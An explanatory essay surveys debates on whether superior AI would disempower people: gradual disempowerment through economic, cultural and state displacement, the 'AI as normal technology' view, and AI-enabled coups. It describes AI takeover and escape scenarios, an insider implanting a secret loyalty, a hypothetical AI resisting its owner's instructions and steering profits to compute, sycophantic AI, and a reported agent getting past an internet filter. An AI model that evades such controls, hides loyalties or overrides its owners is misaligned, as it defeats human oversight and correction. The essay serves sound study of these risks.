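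The arrival of Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would be a reason for alarm, but it would not establish who was in control. The evidence for its arrival would be systems that surpass leading people across many fields and enough computers to run millions of them. An adviser would still need to find out whether the systems follow instructions when they have a chance not to, and whether anyone could cut off their computers or money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's forecasts that AI may be more capable than everyone in one to two years and that it will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. On his forecast, superior ability could therefore arrive while people still held most jobs.

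## The view that humans can be displaced without a takeover

People could lose control of society without AI seizing power. AI might replace them in one role after another, as workers, officials, soldiers and entertainers, because it did the job better or more cheaply. As companies and governments needed people less, they would have less reason to do what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop this view in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and argue that the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, even if no AI system ever sought power.

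### Two earlier versions

Christiano doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world, but *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how things could still slowly go wrong after AI has spread widely. Machine learning relies on trial and error, so it works best on goals that are easy to measure. A system can more easily learn to persuade a voter to support a candidate than to help the voter decide whether to. Police forces would get better at reducing complaints than at preventing crime. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money was having an effect. People would correct such failures until the corrections became too complex for human reasoning. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and also describes a more abrupt danger from systems that seek influence for themselves.

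AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on competition between companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, firms adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and manufacturing then trade with one another too fast for regulators to follow, forming what he calls a production web. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, which makes it hard to show in court that the firms are doing harm. By the time people are sure the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

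Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, then with banks that keep pace, and both versions end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which carries on if one person wanders off and doesn't depend on who is in front. If he is right, correcting or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because other companies would take its place. The story depends on the automated firms' objectives differing from what people want. A firm whose software faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully, and would fall behind only if that faithfulness put it at a disadvantage.

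### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They argue that existing societies, though not necessarily just, serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought, so even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has reason to keep them fed and reasonably cooperative.

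The second reason is that societies have always relied on people, which is easy to overlook because there has never been an exception. Even governments that seized property and committed genocide needed people, and regimes that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI that could do people's work would remove this limit. It would also weaken deliberate control, since workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if the employer doesn't need them.

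### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and that about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People therefore do most of the buying and much of the work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money. The buyer usually has money because somebody else pays for their work. If AI did the work instead, people would lose those wages, and firms would have less reason to make what former workers want.

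Several pressures push firms to replace people with machines. A company that has people check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, while copying a program takes only computing power. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Students and firms also invest less in skills they expect machines to have soon, which makes the machines harder to do without.

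The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich through investments or state payments, perhaps richer than today, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment and medical advice might be very cheap. Either case would be hard to detect from growth figures, since output could rise throughout.

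### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. Beliefs that badly harmed the community that held them tended to disappear when it failed, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly consumed cultural material, because an ideology could then survive without a healthy human population to sustain it.

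Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations online, these entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The example shows that a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. But the harm was small, and companies now usually modify their public models to prevent the behaviour, so people could still suppress it.

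Human culture might also flourish while losing its influence. The paper compares this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson replied that people with money would still decide which culture succeeds. Those who chose things that helped them flourish would visibly do well, and others would copy them. In the discussion that followed, Kulveit objected that culture shapes what consumers want. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts run by people who have almost no money but still influence the views of billionaires. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. Ownership would protect human preferences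 only if the owners wanted to protect them, and a company that earns money from attention may not want to.

### The state

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Soldiers could also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials could use their judgement when applying a bad law. Automating the police, army and civil service would remove these checks, and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it formed. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

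To see the effect on taxation, suppose a country has a national income of 250 billion, of which 150 billion goes to wages and 100 billion to owners of capital. AI then doubles national income but cuts wages to 50 billion. The government taxes both kinds of income at 40% throughout.

| Billions per year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 150 | 50 |
| Capital income | 100 | 450 |
| Tax from wages | 60 | 20 |
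| Tax from capital income | 40 | 180 |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by a tenth | 6 | 2 |
| Extra revenue if capital income rises by a tenth | 4 | 18 |

Suppose a school programme costing 5 billion a year would raise wages by a tenth, and a data-centre subsidy costing the same would raise capital income by a tenth. Before AI, the school programme pays for itself and the subsidy does not. After AI, the school programme loses the government 3 billion a year and the subsidy earns it 13 billion. The budget could shift towards the subsidy without any minister wishing citizens harm, although voters could still insist on the schools.

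Voters could also insist on a share of the money. If the government paid half its new revenue to people who had lived on wages, they would have 130 billion a year after tax, up from 90 billion. They would be richer but relatively disempowered, because more than three-quarters of their income would depend on the government continuing to pay it.

### Do resource states support the comparison?

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it is funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say that these states can act more independently of their citizens, because people who pay no tax take less part in politics and rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

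*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to governments that would tax AI capital instead of workers. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs, services and subsidies. Both look more like the relative case, in which people live fairly comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

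Norway fits the analogy less well. It has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy, so resource revenue does not make every government unresponsive. One possible reason is that Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, and many rich countries would also have them when AI revenue arrived. Another is that Norwegians kept working and paying tax, which people displaced by AI might not do.

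The analogy with oil-rich rentier states may understate the danger in one respect. Oil replaces only the citizens' taxes, so the ruler still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI could also replace. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues use it as an illustration and do not estimate how much less responsive a government becomes as it depends less on its citizens.

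### How a loss in one area weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which one institution might correct another's failures can also spread harm. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence both law and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers has the money and the motive to lobby for rules that let it replace more of them.

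Attempts to correct the problem in one area can also shift it to another. State payments can make up for lost wages but leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Regulating AI-made culture gives that government power over what citizens hear. More direct democracy gives citizens power over the government but leaves policy more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

One of the paper's co-authors complained that Davidson had treated the economy in isolation, and argued that its close ties with culture could as easily pull both away from serving people as keep people in power. This co-author worried most that handing power to AI as fast as possible might become a generally accepted idea. Davidson replied that the paper had not made clear why the three areas, which start out serving people reasonably well, would not keep one another doing so. Neither side gave evidence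 about which direction of influence would be stronger, though the prediction that the process would speed itself up depends on this.

### A threshold without a level or a date

Carlsmith's threshold compares an AI system with the best human experts, and Bostrom's superpowers compare it with the rest of civilisation. The gradual view compares it with the ordinary person who would otherwise do the job, at the wage that person would accept. A cheap translation program can displace translators even if the best translators remain better, and it needs no skill at strategy or war. Kulveit and colleagues noted in 2025 that people were already using AI widely for stories, songs and pictures because it was cheap and could tailor its output to each user, although it could not always match the best humans.

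The argument still requires machines, taken together, to be competitive substitutes for people in almost every role, including the new ones that automation creates. If machines could replace people in only half of all roles, displaced workers could move to the other half and keep some bargaining power there. Many specialised systems could supply the substitutes, so no single system would have to reach a particular level of ability.

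Displacement of this kind would also have no obvious date. Christiano expects no single moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong, and in an illustrative model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise before they collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a clearer threshold. Its definition of permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may keep their formal authority. A society that had delegated most decisions to AI would not meet this definition if it could still reverse the delegation.

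*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how delegation to AI might become irreversible. People would lose the skills they needed to take back control, and removing AI from essential services could become as disruptive as shutting off a power grid. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Measures like this would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could reverse it.

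### Would owners and voters keep control?

Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear, but not that economic power would then pass to machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to owners of capital, who are people. If the systems earn wages, companies can copy them so easily that competition may drive those wages down to the cost of running them. If AI wages stay high, governments can take more than half of them in tax and give the money to people. He also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property, because an owner can let them run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

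He does expect wealth and political power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. Most people would then lose their influence to other humans rather than to machines.

Kulveit replied that owning something is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he cannot spend it or influence taxes as medieval kings did. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf added that a pensioner who loses a pension may not survive, whereas people who can work can survive losing their savings, so living entirely on capital would make people more vulnerable if the state stopped enforcing their property rights. Investors might also fail to keep up with rapid change. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. Davidson thinks that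 AI advisers could invest on people's behalf, and that only severe misalignment would prevent this.

The example of the monarchy only partly supports Kulveit's view. The kings' title outlasted their power, so formal authority is weak evidence of control. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side defeated and executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. This violence makes the monarchy a poor precedent for rulers losing power without noticing.

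Davidson's harder challenge is to explain how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would lose control. There are few of them, they have strong reasons to protect themselves, and they could ask truthful AI for warnings. The paper's co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Each leader who accepted would pressure the others to do the same. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson guesses, very roughly, that scenarios in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The argument that most people could be displaced is more complete than the argument that these leaders could be.

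### Would faithful AI stop it?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects the process to continue even if AI systems are aligned with their users and developers, because people would voluntarily keep giving the systems more power. Kulveit similarly argued in his reply to Davidson that the argument still holds if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well.

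Kulveit described two possibilities for a government's AI, depending on whom it served. If it served the government as an institution, officials might approve decisions that none of them had really made. If it served the president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist it. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't notice and change the system's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

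Davidson does not regard delegation to AI as a loss in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they would get by deciding for themselves. This is a good reason not to count every automated decision as evidence of disempowerment. The argument is less reassuring if people can no longer change the AI's instructions, because they would then depend on the AI having understood those instructions correctly the first time.

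AI that serves each individual faithfully also leaves those individuals competing with one another. If every company's AI faithfully pursues that company's profit, each owner gets what they asked for and Critch's race continues. Davidson thinks truthful AI would help by warning people and making agreements easier to reach. He also doubts that AI would stay only partly aligned for long, because developers could set millions of fast copies to work on the problem while the slow decline was still under way.

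Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and developers stop selling systems whose warnings make the company look bad. People come to believe that AI ought to succeed humanity, partly because this belief justifies what they are already doing. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

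### Resistance and formal models

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes it worse but omit feedback that would slow it. People who expect to lose their position may organise, strike or vote for restrictions well before machines can replace them. The expectation of powerful AI could alone cause serious conflict, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. He therefore expects setbacks, reversals and differences between countries rather than the steady drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

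This objection is strongest for the early years, because resistance would lose force as automation advanced. Strikes work while employers need workers, and protests work while governments need willing police. Christiano also expected popular demands for reform, but thought they would be badly directed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind. Measures of AI ability cannot predict whether people will act early enough, because that depends on politics.

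*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models the opposite expectation mathematically. Governments in the model respond to visible crises and neglect slower dangers, which wears down their staff and expertise and leads them to delegate more to AI. Once human capacity falls below a critical level, rebuilding it costs more than institutions are willing to pay. In simulations this happens within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and rules reserve some attention for high-impact problems. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not data on real governments, so they are not a forecast.

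*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which human economic power is the fraction of all labour income that goes to people. Wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work:

w = w₀ × e^(−λL)

Here w₀ is the starting wage, L is the share of work done by AI, and λ sets how quickly wages fall. When AI does half the work, wages are about 61% of their starting level if λ is 1 and about 22% if λ is 3. The model assumes the exponential decline instead of deriving it from how firms and workers behave. Its measure of power also leaves out income from capital, so a person who lived on dividends and controlled a large company would count as having no economic power.

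## The view that superior ability leaves power with people

Machines could become better than people at most work while people kept the power. Writers reach this conclusion in two different ways. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect machines' ability to turn into power slowly, within limits that people set. Davidson, who doubted that owners would lose control of their machines, and two colleagues worry that a few people could use those machines to rule everyone else.

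### Intelligence, capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. They use the word "normal" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to advise on how to treat it. They expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

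Narayanan and Kapoor begin by objecting to the word "intelligence", which they split into two concepts, "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to what Bales calls power-to. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, in laws, budgets and people's willingness to give it access. A system that redesigned itself would still face those limits.

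Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is human history. People can change their surroundings far more than their distant ancestors could, although their brains are much the same, because they have better tools and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they think a machine should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. The standard a machine must beat therefore rises as AI improves, as it did in the LessWrong dispute over "strategically superhuman" agents.

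Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because fast computation gives machines a decisive advantage in it. In slides that share the title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human performance from limits that come from the task itself, as in writing, or from missing knowledge, as in medical research. Extra computing power helps most with the computational limits, and he thinks most tasks are not like chess. He and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both are political skills, so they were predicting that machines would not cross an important part of the threshold for dominance.

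### Why ability takes time to matter

Narayanan's slides divide the path from a new capability to its social effects into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models, and companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Individuals then start using the product, and eventually organisations, laws and habits adapt to it.

Each stage faces delays. Researchers concentrate on the same ideas, and a model that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to sell. Users need time to learn, and organisations need to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories. Slow adoption also holds back invention. Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which it can do only as fast as people allow it to do real work.

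Narayanan cites radiology as a case where AI's ability has not led to workers being replaced. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that the profession is now forecast to grow for decades, and he doesn't attribute this to any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI. A job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case a machine could pass Carlsmith's test of outperforming the best experts without putting them out of work.

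Slow diffusion doesn't rebut Kulveit and colleagues, however, because the gradual disempowerment they describe could take decades too. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also holds only if people do the work of controlling AI and their control is real.

### Control without trusting the system

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make an economic argument and a safety argument, and say that a reader could accept either one alone. The economic argument is that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it (training it to share their values). They write that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

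Supporters of this view don't propose that a person approve every action. An official who has to approve thousands of decisions a day will soon approve them without reading them, and a business that insists on real review may lose to a less careful rival. Engineers already have less laborious methods, including monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs. They also follow a rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires. For example, an AI system that answers questions about bills needs to read invoices but not to send payments. However clever the system became, it would have little power as long as the restriction held.

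Narayanan and Kapoor add that businesses have their own reasons to keep control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. This argument is less convincing when a system makes money for its user and harms somebody else, as in Critch's production web, where the firms are doing very well.

### Do people still count if AI does the thinking?

In *AI is not normal technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens accepts that institutions adopt technology slowly, but argues that the slowness comes from the institutions, not from AI, and that a slow transformation can still differ from every earlier one. AI can supply ideas, whereas previous technologies gave people better ways to carry out their own.

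Another objection in the same reply is that the comparison with people who use AI is true by construction, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human. Chess is the cautionary example. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone, but according to oliviahelens, the human stopped being useful around 2013.

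Researchers could avoid the circularity by measuring what the person adds, which is the score of a person working with an AI system minus the score of the same system working alone. If the AI answers 80% of questions correctly both with and without the person, the person has added nothing. The contribution can also be negative, if the person overrules correct answers.

A contribution of zero would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about intelligence, but not necessarily their claims about power. For example, the owner of a chess program can sell or delete it even if they cannot beat it.

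In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives a different reason to distinguish the two. He argues that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. In reply, oliviahelens says that powerful people obtain intelligence by hiring physicists, so power requires intelligence even if it also requires other things, and that computers could hire people and other AI systems. To do that, a system would need money and accounts, which it would have to steal or get from someone.

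The prediction about superhuman skills has also drawn objections. *AI is not normal technology* cites work on protein structures, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, a gain in accuracy rather than speed. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so they are unlikely to be near the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that human forecasting depends on data, training and tools, not on biology. They think suitably trained teams with simple software already get nearly everything they can from the available data.

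Alexander was also surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They replied that a better design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system, but conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called their essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, but gave the same possibility as the main reason it might be mistaken.

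### Agreement with the authors of *AI 2027*

According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), *AI 2027* forecasts that within two years AI agents will outdo people at nearly all tasks. In November 2025 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought three *AI 2027* authors together with Narayanan and Kapoor to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

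The most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", or strong artificial general intelligence. The joint essay uses this term for systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best humans, and that do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. All six writers agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

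Both sides therefore accept that some level of ability would make the comparison with electricity inadequate. They disagree about how AI might reach it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard general ability as a property of a system and its environment together, so they think it would take long experience in the real world and don't expect a laboratory to produce it by training ever larger models. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. When the joint essay appeared, the three *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

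The six agreed that alignment is unsolved and that tests will sometimes fail to detect misaligned systems. They said current AI should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor believe other controls can make up for imperfect alignment, whereas *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. All six thought rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, because outsiders would have no chance to respond.

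### How the claims have fared in 2026

Events have supported the claim about diffusion more than the claims about ability. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen only from 18% to 22% in eight months, although AI companies' revenue grew much faster.

The forecasting prediction is close to being tested. *AI is not normal technology* cites a finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models had passed the median member of the public. They still trailed "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, by about 20%, but the institute projected that they would catch up by mid-2027. Matching superforecasters would not refute the prediction as worded, because Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking especially of trained teams with software. A clear lead over such teams would refute it.

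The same reply cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. That counts against any general claim that machines can't out-argue people. But Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not do much better than trained people at getting someone to act against their own interests, which is different from changing someone's mind in a debate. The reply also mentions suicides after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are alarming, but they include no comparison with trained people.

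The joint essay underestimated progress in at least one field. Its writers expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. A mathematical result needs no laboratory or customers, so it avoids most of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that control doesn't seem particularly hard looks too confident. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past a filter on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. The filter was the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it failed at one of the best-equipped companies in the field. Still, people noticed and were able to stop the training, which supports their broader claim that control does not depend on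 any single barrier.

### Rule by the people who direct AI

Human control could mean control by very few humans. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Davidson discussed the paper with Daniel Filan (2025) in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, starting with how people stage coups without AI.

People plotting to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse, warn the public or change sides. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation, and they would lose that bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same loss, but they think it can happen without anyone planning it.

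If each of n participants independently has a 1% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^n.

| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody exposes it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 50 | about 61% |
| 10 | about 90% |

The 1% figure is invented, and real people influence one another, so one refusal may lead to many more. Still, the calculation shows why replacing most of the participants matters even if a few remain. Copies of one AI system are also less independent than people, so if one copy obeys an illegal order, the others probably will too. This similarity between copies could also protect a country if its developers had trained the system to refuse such orders.

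Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a group could get into this position:

- A head of state or a chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person and not to the law.
- Someone inside an AI company could give a system a secret loyalty. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, including to systems that an army later adopts.
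- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

All three require very capable AI. The first also requires the state to have handed much of its work to AI, so slow adoption would give some protection. It would protect less against exclusive access, because a company can use its best system long before anyone else adopts it. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on how past coups worked and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

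Narayanan shares part of this concern. In his slides, he recommends worrying about unchecked capitalism rather than superintelligence, and he warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. Restricting advanced AI to a few approved organisations would reduce the number of places a rogue system could escape from, but it would also leave fewer people able to resist a coup by one of those organisations.

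*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI takeover and mechanisms that concentrate power as separate challenges, but they may be hard to separate in practice. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a person who seized power with AI would have to trust the systems to do it, and could not easily use other humans to keep them in check. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. In that case, the coup would begin as human domination in Bales's sense and end as machine dominance, perhaps without the ruler realising it at first.

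### Whose power is it?

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and people. It finds that AI's power is now most obvious in its influence over what people accept as fact and how they interpret those facts. One could equally credit that influence to the companies that train and operate the systems. To decide between these descriptions, it helps to ask who can revoke a system's access, who keeps the gains and who sets its goals.

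In a hypothetical company that rents out holiday flats, an AI system sets the prices, answers guests, hires cleaners and negotiates leases. The company has one shareholder and makes a profit of 1 million a year.

The shareholder can revoke the system's access by changing the passwords, the developer can disable the system, and the bank can freeze the account. But if nobody else knows how to run the business, and switching the system off would cost 2 million in lost bookings, the shareholder has a financial reason to tolerate any misconduct expected to cost less than that. The shareholder could test the arrangement by shutting the system out for a week to see whether its access really ends and whether the business survives.

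If the shareholder receives the profit and spends it, the shareholder clearly keeps the gains. But the system might put nearly all the profit into more computing power every year, on the grounds that this will pay off later. The shareholder would then get steadily richer on paper, but the system would in practice be deciding how to spend the money, possibly for good commercial reasons.

The shareholder may have told the system to maximise profit within the law, but the developer's training also shaped what it does. To find out whose wishes prevail, the shareholder could give an instruction that the system has advised against, such as paying cleaners more at the expense of profit. The shareholder still sets the system's goals if it carries out the instruction in full, but somebody or something else does if it keeps giving reasons not to.

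The answers may point to different parties, as these three versions of the company show.

| | Shareholder checks the system | Shareholder has stopped checking | Insider has given the system a secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can revoke access** | The shareholder | The shareholder, at a cost of 2 million | The shareholder, who sees no reason to |
| **Who keeps the gains** | The shareholder | The company, which spends them as the system decides | The shareholder, apart from what the insider diverts |
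| **Who sets the goals** | The shareholder | The system drafts them and the shareholder signs | The insider |
| **Who has the power** | The shareholder | Increasingly the system | Largely the insider |

Revocation matters most, because someone who can withdraw access without losing too much can eventually correct the rest. But the power to revoke is of little use to people who don't know anything is wrong. The shareholder could run the company for years without seeing any sign of a secret loyalty, so outside auditors would have to look for one.

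### What the law lets AI own

In law, the gains belong to people and companies. No US state lets an AI system own property in its own name, and some states have ruled it out explicitly. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or officers.

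Courts have ruled similarly on inventions. A US federal appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 held that only a natural person can be an inventor under patent law. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons", but the EU has not created that status.

These rules don't stop AI from running something that can own property. A company is a legal person that can hold a bank account and sign contracts. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires the directors of a corporation to be human, but allows one company to manage a limited liability company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Some lawyers doubt that courts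 would accept this.

A system that wanted property might not need such a device. In Karnofsky's scenario, machines buy sites through human allies, and the shareholder who has stopped checking already legally owns a business that somebody else runs. Laws against AI personhood therefore determine who has legal title, which is useful in a dispute, but not who makes the decisions.

Laws like Utah's may matter more for revocation. An owner today can delete an AI system as freely as any other software. If the system had legal rights, it or someone acting for it could ask a court to stop the deletion. Laws like Utah's prevent this and keep the decision with the owner. This protects human control, including that of an owner who is using the system to seize power.

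### What would count against each view

Better AI test results would do little to refute Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. They wrote in their guide that a disappointing new model should not count in favour of the thesis, nor a breakthrough against it. This is consistent with the thesis, which is about what happens when people deploy AI, but it rules out much of the evidence their critics rely on.

They have accepted other tests. According to a participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. "Fairly general" is open to interpretation, and the joint essay said that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. The deployment of strong AGI by about 2035 would be a clearer failure of their view, by their own account.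 So would banks, hospitals and ministries handing important decisions to AI within a few years and then being unable to take them back.

The argument about coups would be weaker if AI systems reliably refused to help anyone seize power, including their owners, and independent auditors could confirm this. It would also be weaker if automated armies and ministries still needed thousands of people to maintain and supply them, since those people could refuse. Evidence that leaders can't control their own systems would also count against it, but the danger would then come from the machines. The commenter on *AI-enabled coups* noted that if the systems took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, alignment would seem to be working.

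## Whether economic superiority must come before dominance

Machines might have to out-produce people before they could dominate them. If so, people would see a warning in ordinary economic statistics, because output would surge while they could still respond. Kulveit and colleagues imply something like this sequence, since in their account machines displace people partly by taking over the economy. Bostrom's account doesn't require it, because a project could keep its system secret and go straight from AI research to control.

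### Two definitions based on growth

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used to count copies, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At ten times that rate, it would double in under three years. Because the definition depends on what would happen if the software were used, a program could qualify while it was still in the laboratory and growth was still 3%.

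Christiano measures the speed of a takeoff by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would require faster growth than the world economy has ever had. He expects AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so by then AI would account for a large part of the economy. AI companies' revenue is still far below that.

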